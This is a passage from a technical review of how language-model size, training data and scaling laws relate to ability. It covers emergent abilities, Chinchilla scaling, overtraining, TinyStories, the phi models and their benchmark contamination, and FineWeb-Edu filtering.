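Five months later, many of the same researchers made a broader claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They plotted published scores against training compute and found that, for emergent abilities, scores stay at the level of random guessing and then rise well above it, a rise that nobody could predict from the flat part alone.

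Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues thought this could mean that answering questions across many subjects requires a model above some threshold size, unless the model can look things up.

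GPT-3 had done no better than chance at judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because it read text in only one direction. PaLM also reads in one direction, but it beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters. This encouraged people to expect that more scale would fix other failures too.

The list of thresholds in the paper is much less tidy than the idea of a single barrier at 100 billion:

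| Ability | Size at which it appeared | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | 40M | LaMDA |
| Recognising toxic comments | 7.1B | Gopher |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 13B | GPT-3 |
| Gains from chain of thought on word problems | 68B | LaMDA |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 175B | GPT-3 |
| Same word, same meaning | 540B | PaLM |

The largest threshold is 13,500 times the smallest, which belongs to a model that would have fitted on a phone in 2019. Wei and colleagues said they were not claiming that any particular scale was necessary. They said better data or training methods could lower a threshold, and gave examples. On 14 tasks, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance where GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions had at first helped only at 68 billion parameters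 or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model. People rated answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, above those of much larger models.

Readers did not always keep these qualifications. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (December 2022) says that reasoning seems to appear only in models with around 100 billion parameters. It suggests that using large models for general reasoning problems may be more effective than training small ones for specific tasks.

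### The dispute over metrics

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer is L, so that it gets each token right with probability p = e^(−L). If the answer has k tokens and earns credit only when all of them are correct, then

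accuracy ≈ p^k

For a five-token answer, raising the accuracy on each token from 50 to 60 percent raises the accuracy on the whole answer from 3 to 8 percent, which is easy to miss on a small test. Raising it from 80 to 90 percent raises whole-answer accuracy from 33 to 59 percent. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. This calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is not true, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

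Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need correcting, instead of all-or-nothing, the jumps became gradual slopes. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict. The earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish its accuracy from zero.

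For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored LaMDA on several multiple-choice tasks using the probabilities it gave to the options, the sudden improvements disappeared.

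Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility in their paper on emergence. They measured loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose accuracy was flat. But they thought the scoring didn't fully explain emergence, because many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Schaeffer replies, citing the multiple-choice result, that ranking the right option first is also all-or-nothing, so a model can move steadily closer to doing it without any improvement in accuracy.

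This argument is more useful for forecasting than for small models. A model that gets each digit right half the time still gets about 97 of every 100 five-digit answers wrong, and someone who wants a sum needs all the digits. Stanford HAI, a research institute at the university, quotes Schaeffer agreeing that larger models perform better. The argument helps small models indirectly, because if their progress on a task is real but hidden, researchers can measure it and try to speed it up without waiting for a larger model.

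### Loss as a better guide than size

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, accepted that some jumps are real but doubted that size causes them. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on different amounts of text, using the same mix of text, tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. Models with the same training loss got about the same scores, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more tokens.

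On eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and word problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to climb.

Du and colleagues also checked whether scoring could explain the flat part. They rescored the exam questions by the probability each model gave to the right answer, and the threshold remained. Under the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, models did seem to improve before reaching the threshold. This score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25 percent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Models above the threshold loss were improving only towards 0.75, because they were learning to spread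 their guesses evenly and had not yet learned any answers.

The result also explains why thresholds in size had appeared in the first place. With the amount of text fixed, loss depends on size roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability needs a loss below some value η, the model must have at least N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. In the GPT-3 series every model trained on 300 billion tokens, so a threshold in loss would look exactly like a threshold in size. More training text lowers the loss at a given size, and so lowers the number of parameters needed.

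This is only partly good news for small models. Du and colleagues trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to guessing on the four hard benchmarks. A small model could in principle reach a lower loss, but that does not mean a 300-million-parameter model can do so on general web text. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this mix of text and this tokenizer. The HyperCLOVA experiments had already shown that loss can stop predicting ability when the training text changes. The finding that models with the same loss have the same ability is therefore weak evidence about a small model trained on different, carefully chosen text.

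### What survives of the threshold

In 2021, language models were normally trained on a few hundred billion tokens of mixed web text and then prompted without further training. The evidence still indicates that models trained and used this way usually needed tens of billions of parameters to do well on broad exam questions or multi-step word problems. The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 is not good at either, whichever metric is used.

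The evidence for treating 100 billion parameters as a special number is much weaker. The sizes at which abilities appeared varied enormously between tasks and fell within months as training improved, and the available models were often too far apart in size to locate these thresholds precisely. Sudden changes also occur in small models, where *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumping together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some claimed cases of emergence but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures during single training runs. Researchers don't yet know whether these sharp changes reflect a change in how the model works internally.

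Some of the apparent threshold may also have come from testing models with prompts, which favours large models because they are better at using them. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. Schick and Schütze's fine-tuned ALBERT had already shown in 2020 how much a small model's results could depend on the method used.

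### Cost and access

Most researchers could not do useful research if it required models with 100 billion parameters. Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs, or 1,082,990 GPU-hours. *Pythia* (2023), which describes a family of open models for research, lists 2,540 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU for a model with 410 million parameters. One machine with eight of these GPUs could complete that many GPU-hours in about 13 days, but would need more than 15 years to complete as many as BLOOM used.

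Companies built six of the eight models in the table at the start of this section without a university as a named partner. The groups behind the other two had access to unusually large machines. BigScience had the French supercomputer, and the Tsinghua team and its company partner had a cluster of 768 GPUs for 60 days. *BLOOM* says that the cost of large models kept most researchers from helping to develop them, evaluating them or routinely using them. The paper adds that EleutherAI, a collective that releases open models, was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience.

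Paid access let more people use the largest models, but it limited what they could learn. In 2021 AI21 Labs offered Jurassic-1 through its own hosted service, AI21 Studio (KDnuggets, *Jurassic-1 Language Models and AI21 Studio*, 2021). Customers could not always tell which model they were testing, so some of the evidence on the effects of model size depended on guesses about commercial products. OpenAI's documentation did not give the sizes of the models it sold, so Lieber and colleagues inferred them by comparing scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. The GPT-3 sizes in the chain-of-thought results are also presumed, and Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published result on one reading test through the paid interface.

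### Lost prestige, continued use

Wei and colleagues described the move from task-specific to general-purpose models as a sociological change in their field. A single prompted model sometimes took the record from a specialised one, as GPT-3 did on TriviaQA and PaLM did on three arithmetic benchmarks. A small fine-tuned model could still suit a particular job, but it was less likely to set a record that other researchers would notice.

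Teams building the largest models still used smaller ones to make decisions. BigScience tested most of BLOOM's design choices on models with 1.3 billion parameters, because repeated experiments at full size would have cost too much. This practice came into question when other researchers reported that unusually large internal values appeared in models above 6.7 billion parameters. The BLOOM team acknowledged that results from its test models might not carry over to the final one.

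Small models also remained available. Meta released OPT in sizes down to 125 million parameters, and BigScience trained a 559-million-parameter BLOOM on 341 billion tokens, nearly as many as it used for the full model. *BLOOM* still describes fine-tuning as an effective way to get good results from limited labelled data. In March 2023, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, OpenAI's paid service still offered a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 alongside the 175-billion-parameter one.

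## 2022 and 2023: training smaller models on more text

In March 2022, DeepMind concluded that it had made its language model Gopher about four times too large. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued that the leading laboratories were using too much of their compute to make models larger and too little to train them on more text. Eleven months later, Meta also considered the cost of running a finished model, and released one with 7 billion parameters. This shift toward smaller models did not extend to those below one billion parameters, and a formula from the DeepMind paper helps explain why.

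### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget in three ways:

- They trained each of a range of sizes for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the loss plotted against size forms a valley. The bottom of the valley is the best size.
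- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

| Method | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each compute level | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Under the 2020 rule, it would have used 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. Increasing both at the same rate keeps their ratio constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 400 million parameters should be trained on 8 billion tokens, and one the size of GPT-3 on 3.7 trillion, 12 times what OpenAI used.

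To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60.0 for Gopher, and 65.1 percent on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, compared with 54.4. At a quarter of Gopher's size, it also needed less compute to run and fine-tune.

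The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. With four times as much training text, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test passages. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale. But in a smaller test, at 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters also beat one with 4.7 billion, roughly the size the 2020 rule recommended.

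### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers usually lower it during training, and the final loss tends to be lower when the decline ends at the same time as the training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

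The explanation is plausible but accounts for only a small part of the discrepancy. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time. Their reproduction gave an exponent for parameters of 0.84 before any adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens per update. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.88 before that adjustment and 0.73 after it.

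| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no learning-rate decay | 0.50 |

Leaving out the output layer understated the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. The warm-up at the start of training, when the learning rate is still rising, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

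Simulations in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* also suggest that leaving embeddings out of the 2020 parameter count contributed to the error. How much each mistake contributed is debatable, since the effect of each correction could depend on the order in which they are applied. But the largest mistakes all distorted the results most for the smallest models. The 2020 case for very large models rested partly on small models that the researchers had trained badly and whose compute they had miscounted.

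### The loss formula and its floor

The formula from the third method is the most useful part of the paper for thinking about small models:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens.

| | E | A | a | B | b |
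|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fit | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) published the corrected fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They noticed that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, whereas the other two methods implied 20, the ratio DeepMind chose. The formula's margins of error were also so narrow that achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. They recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula, which then gave about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that they had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. Rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit even worse.

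Under the published fit, a model with 500 million parameters has a size penalty of 406.4 / (5 × 10^8)^0.34, or 0.45 nats. On 10 billion tokens, the data penalty, the only term that more text reduces, is 410.7 / (10^10)^0.28, or 0.65 nats. The predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.45 + 0.65 = 2.79 nats.

| | Loss, published fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B parameters, 10 billion tokens | 2.79 | 2.73 |
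| 0.5B parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| 0.5B parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 2.32 | 2.36 |
| 0.5B parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| 0.5B parameters, unlimited tokens | 2.14 | 2.27 |
| 175B parameters, 300 billion tokens (GPT-3) | 2.00 | 2.01 |

The last row is an estimate of how a model of GPT-3's size would score after training on that many tokens of DeepMind's text, not OpenAI's own measurement. Going from 10 billion to 10 trillion tokens closes about 70 percent of the small model's gap to GPT-3 under the published fit, and nearly 60 percent under the corrected one. This is equivalent to choosing among about 9 or 10 equally likely tokens instead of 15 or 16. Even with unlimited text, the small model would not match GPT-3's loss. The smallest model that could would have 1.4 billion parameters by the published fit and 6 billion by the corrected one.

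The height of the floor is uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the lower-compute Chinchilla runs and gets an E of 1.91, which would put the floor for a 500-million-parameter model at about 2.36. The table also applies the formula far outside the range of most of the original data. Ten trillion tokens is 20,000 per parameter for this model, and few of the original runs went beyond 100. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but all three fits put the floor well above GPT-3's loss.

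### The cost of running a model

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a developer who wants a certain level of performance should care more about how cheaply the model runs than how quickly it trains. A smaller model that trains for longer can cost less overall.

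Meta trained the two smaller LLaMA models, with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens each, and the two larger ones, with 33 and 65 billion, on 1.4 trillion each. All of the text was publicly available, and most of it came from filtered web pages. The smallest model was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, more than seven times the Chinchilla ratio, and was still improving when training ended.

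The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, including MMLU (46.9 against 43.9 percent), with about a quarter of the training compute. It could run on a single GPU. The loss formula predicts roughly equal loss for the two models, so LLaMA's newer architecture and better-filtered text may explain its higher scores.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. To the usual estimate for training, they added the cost of running the model, about 2 operations per parameter for each token:

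total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. They then looked for the N and D that reach a chosen loss at the lowest total. One of their cases is a developer who plans a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. The next table works this out from the published formula before rounding, and adds a 3-billion-parameter model for comparison. All three models reach the same loss. Compute is in units of 10^22 FLOP.

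| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 0.62 trillion | 4.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| 7B | 1.33 trillion | 5.6 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 3B | 9.5 trillion | 17.2 | 1.2 | 18.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter model takes an extra 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train but uses 1.2 × 10^10 fewer FLOP for each token it processes. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 640 billion tokens, or 21 months at a billion tokens a day. At 2 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues estimate that the model reduces total compute for training and inference by 17 percent. With the corrected constants, the savings offset the extra training compute after about 330 billion tokens.

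Counting operations probably understates the benefit of training a smaller model on more text. A model generates its answers one token at a time, which can leave a GPU about 99 percent idle, while training typically uses 40 to 60 percent of the GPU's capacity. When Sardana and colleagues used realistic prices, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens cost 36 percent more than the cheapest model of equal quality. A similar comparison based on operations had shown a difference of only 1.3 percent.

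They also checked whether small models keep learning for that long by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling. This is good evidence that overtraining works below one billion parameters, but weaker evidence against a floor, since loss can keep falling as it approaches a floor. The gains at these extreme ratios were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts, so a real 500-million-parameter model would probably gain less from 10 trillion tokens than the earlier table suggests.

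### A side effect of overtraining

Small models often need fine-tuning to be useful, and very long pretraining can make fine-tuning less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies trained on more text always performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 points lower on an instruction-following test than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 points lower on several general benchmarks. It performed no better than a copy with half as much pretraining.

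They did not see this in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which had far fewer tokens per parameter. In controlled experiments with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower rate limits the damage but can also limit what the model learns.

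Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this fragility comes mainly from lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, not from the number of tokens. In their account, the lower rate lets the model settle into a state where small parameter changes raise the loss sharply. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped just when the learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every controlled run, and the models trained for longer were still more fragile.

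This forgetting looks treatable. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser that favours parameter values where nearby values also have a low loss. With a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, this cut the forgetting caused by fine-tuning on code by 80 percent. The method roughly doubles the computation needed for each update, but most of the benefit remains if developers use it only near the end of pretraining. On a newer OLMo model with a billion parameters, using it for a short final phase reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics. Similarly, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that holding parameters closer to zero can make the pretrained model slightly worse but the fine-tuned one better. These results are a reason to change the methods used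 in long training runs, but only a weak reason to shorten the runs.

### Why the first wave stopped at 7 billion

The cost table suggests that the main reason was the amount of text required. Halving the size of the 13-billion-parameter model took about twice as much text, which Meta had. Going down to 3 billion parameters would have taken 9.5 trillion tokens, nearly seven times LLaMA's entire training set, and would have saved computation overall only after the model had processed about 6 trillion tokens in use. The corrected formula still requires 7 trillion training tokens. It also implies that a model cannot match a compute-optimal one more than about seven times its size, however much text it is trained on, so a 500-million-parameter model could not replace the 13-billion-parameter one.

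Researchers also had less to gain from going smaller. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up about 13 GB, so they could already run it on one GPU. It was also close to the size at which scores on broad tests fell to near chance. LLaMA got 35.1 percent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25. Google's 8-billion-parameter PaLM, trained on less text, got 25.4. The smaller models that Du and colleagues later trained also stayed near chance on such questions.

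The Chinchilla rule also gave developers no reason to build a model below a billion parameters. Under the rule, 400 million parameters is the best size for a training run of 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018, and the best size grows with compute. Meta kept training models of around 7 billion parameters on more text, reaching 15 trillion tokens with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024. However, the rule's constants were fitted to models trained on ordinary web pages, books and code, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was good.

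## 2023 and 2024: small models trained on curated and synthetic text

GPT-2's 124-million-parameter version rarely writes more than a few words that make sense together. In *TinyStories* (May 2023), Eldan and Li of Microsoft asked whether English is too hard for a model that small, or whether web text gives it too much else to learn. They had larger models write children's stories, which are much simpler than web text, and trained models with 1 to 33 million parameters on them. The better models wrote coherent stories several paragraphs long.

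### TinyStories

The training stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were told to use only words that a three-year-old would probably know. Just asking for stories gave very repetitive results, even with highly random sampling. So for each story, Eldan and Li picked a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 words and told the model to use all three. They also asked for random features such as dialogue, a moral or a bad ending. One prompt required "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending. In the story it produced, a girl decorates her room in an ancient house, and then a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

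The simple vocabulary also saved parameters, because Eldan and Li could keep just the 10,000 most common tokens. Their smallest model, with 8 layers and a width of 64, has about 390,000 parameters in its layers and 640,000 in its embedding table. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the table would have needed 3.2 million. Each model with up to 35 million parameters took at most 30 hours to train on one GPU.

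Eldan and Li used GPT-4 to grade the models' writing. They wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stopped mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. They presented the completions to GPT-4 as a student's exercise and had it comment on each one before giving marks out of ten.

| Model | Layers | Width | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1M | 8 | 64 | 6.14 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
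| TinyStories, 3M | 8 | 128 | 7.23 | 5.97 | 7.10 |
| TinyStories, 9M | 8 | 256 | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 |
| TinyStories, 28M | 8 | 512 | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| TinyStories, 21M | 1 | 1,024 | 7.77 | 6.36 | 7.47 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 12 | 768 | 5.40 | 3.70 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 36 | 1,280 | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

Even the smallest model had passable grammar. Consistency with the opening improved most between the first two sizes. The 28-million-parameter model was still much less creative than GPT-4.

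Factual knowledge depended more on a model's width, and keeping track of the story depended more on its depth. The one-layer model completed some factual prompts correctly but failed every test of context. When a girl called Jane asked Alice and Jack for their names, Jack replied in the model's continuation that he was Jane. Simple reasoning appeared at larger sizes. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother refuses her a dog, and she asks for something else "instead". In the 9-million-parameter model's continuation she asks her father for a dog, while in the 28-million-parameter model's she asks him for a cat.

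The models did not just copy their training data. Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories short, had the models finish them, and compared the new endings with the originals. Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the new endings appeared nowhere in the training data. They say they could not measure a subtler kind of memorisation, in which a model reuses a plot and changes the details.

Restricting the world the text describes makes the task easier because the model has far fewer facts to store and the text is more predictable. The 28-million-parameter model has a loss of 1.20 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 3.3 equally likely tokens. The Chinchilla fits estimate a minimum loss of 1.69 to 1.91 nats on general text, even for an infinitely large model. This comparison is rough because the tokenizers differ, but it shows how much the achievable loss depends on the text. The restriction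 also makes the comparison with GPT-2 somewhat unfair, since GPT-2 had to learn the rest of the web too. TinyStories is good evidence that grammar and a little common sense need few parameters, but weak evidence of how many a model needs for general use.

### phi-1 and its three datasets

In June 2023, a larger Microsoft group that included Eldan and Li applied the idea to writing Python programs. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, argued that ordinary code is a poor way to learn programming. Many files make no sense without other files, much of the code only sets constants or configures buttons, and the interesting algorithms are often buried in badly documented functions. They built three datasets to replace it:

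| Dataset | Tokens | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered code | about 6 billion | GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected from 35 billion tokens |
| Textbooks | under 1 billion | GPT-3.5 wrote them, with prompts that varied the topic and audience |
| Exercises | about 180 million | GPT-3.5 wrote about 880,000 short functions with descriptions, with prompts that varied the function names |

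They trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the filtered code and textbooks for about eight passes, or just over 50 billion tokens. Then they fine-tuned it on the exercises. They trained a 350-million-parameter version, phi-1-small, the same way.

The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 descriptions of Python functions. A model solves a problem if the function it writes passes automatic checks. phi-1 solved 50.6 percent on the first attempt, and phi-1-small solved 45 percent. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6 percent, or 40.8 percent with a better prompt. CodeGen-Mono, an earlier code model with 350 million parameters, solved 12.8 percent.

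Experiments with the 350-million-parameter model separate the effects of the datasets:

| Training text | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered code, about 200 billion tokens | 12.2% |
| Filtered code, about 76 billion tokens | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on exercises | 45% |

Filtering gave a better result with less than half the training. The exercises, the smallest dataset, produced by far the largest gain, about 25 points. They also raised the larger model's score from 29 to 51 percent. Having nearly four times as many parameters added less than 6 points.

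### Had the phi models seen the test?

The exercises have the same form as HumanEval problems, a description of a function followed by the code. Such a large gain could mean that the model had learned to program, or that its training data contained close copies of the test problems.

Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the exercises and HumanEval. They found four and judged all of them coincidences. This is a weak check, since a reworded problem may share few exact phrases with the original. They therefore also compared the meaning and syntactic structure of the code and removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems. Even when retrained without 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises, phi-1 scored 45.1 percent, above StarCoder's 41.5 in the same comparison. They concluded that contamination did not explain the result.

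Their more detailed figures are less favourable. The next table splits HumanEval into problems with and without a close match among the exercises, using their narrowest definition of similarity.

| Model | 71 problems with a match | 93 problems without |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 81.7% | 26.9% |
| phi-1, retrained without the matches | 74.6% | 32.3% |
| StarCoder | 57.7% | 29.0% |

phi-1 led StarCoder only on problems that resembled its exercises, and was roughly level with it on the others. A separate team wrote 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 got 52 percent and StarCoder 51. Gunasekar and colleagues describe this lead as significant, but it is effectively a tie, which is still impressive for a model one-twelfth of StarCoder's size. On the same problems, phi-1-small got 45 percent and CodeGen-Mono, which is the same size, got 19. This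 gap is probably the best evidence in the paper that the data made a small model better at programming in general.

In September, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. The new model, phi-1.5, had 1.3 billion parameters and did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nearly all the benchmarks. A version trained only on filtered web text beat every existing model of similar size, including one trained on the full web dataset, of which this version used only 15 percent. Machine-written text was therefore not the only reason for the phi models' success.

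The best outside test of contamination came from the company Scale AI, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). For the paper, people wrote 1,205 new school word problems, called GSM1k, to match those in GSM8K, without using language models. Other people who tried to pick out the one new problem from a set of five succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. People working under a time limit also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so the new set is probably no harder.

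Nearly every Phi model scored lower on the new problems. The accuracy of phi-2, the successor to phi-1.5, fell by 6 percent. The leading commercial models showed little or no drop. Across all models, those more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even the most overfitted models could reason about problems they had not seen.

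The phi models' training text may resemble tests because textbooks and tests cover the same skills. People also prepare for programming exams by doing exercises. The pruning experiment gives this explanation some support. StarCoder, which had not trained on phi-1's exercises, also did about twice as well on the matched problems as on the rest, so they are probably standard problems that any programming course would include. After fine-tuning, phi-1 also got better at using graphics libraries that never appeared in the exercises, although the evidence is a handful of examples chosen by its developers. Grammatical mistakes in a prompt, however, substantially worsened phi-1's answers. The phi models seem to have real skills, but their scores on older tests overstate them, modestly on school arithmetic and more on HumanEval.

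### FineWeb-Edu

Microsoft released phi-1 but kept some details of its synthetic data secret. In 2024, Hugging Face applied a similar filtering method to text from across the web and published the data, the code and the test models. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, cleaned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl to produce FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They judged each cleaning step by training models that were identical except for their training text.

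Removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once did not work as expected. It deleted up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots, and in one from 2013, the text that survived was worse than the text that was removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better. The rule from T5's dataset that kept only lines ending in punctuation helped more than any of T5's other rules but discarded about 30 percent of the tokens. The researchers replaced it with a looser rule that dropped pages where hardly any lines ended in punctuation, which removed only 10 percent.

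The educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, took three more steps:

- Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on primary- and middle-school material, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages such as research abstracts.
- Penedo and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict these ratings from an embedding of each page, which is a list of numbers that summarises its content.
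- They ran this cheap classifier on all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU-hours, and kept pages with a score of at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the total.

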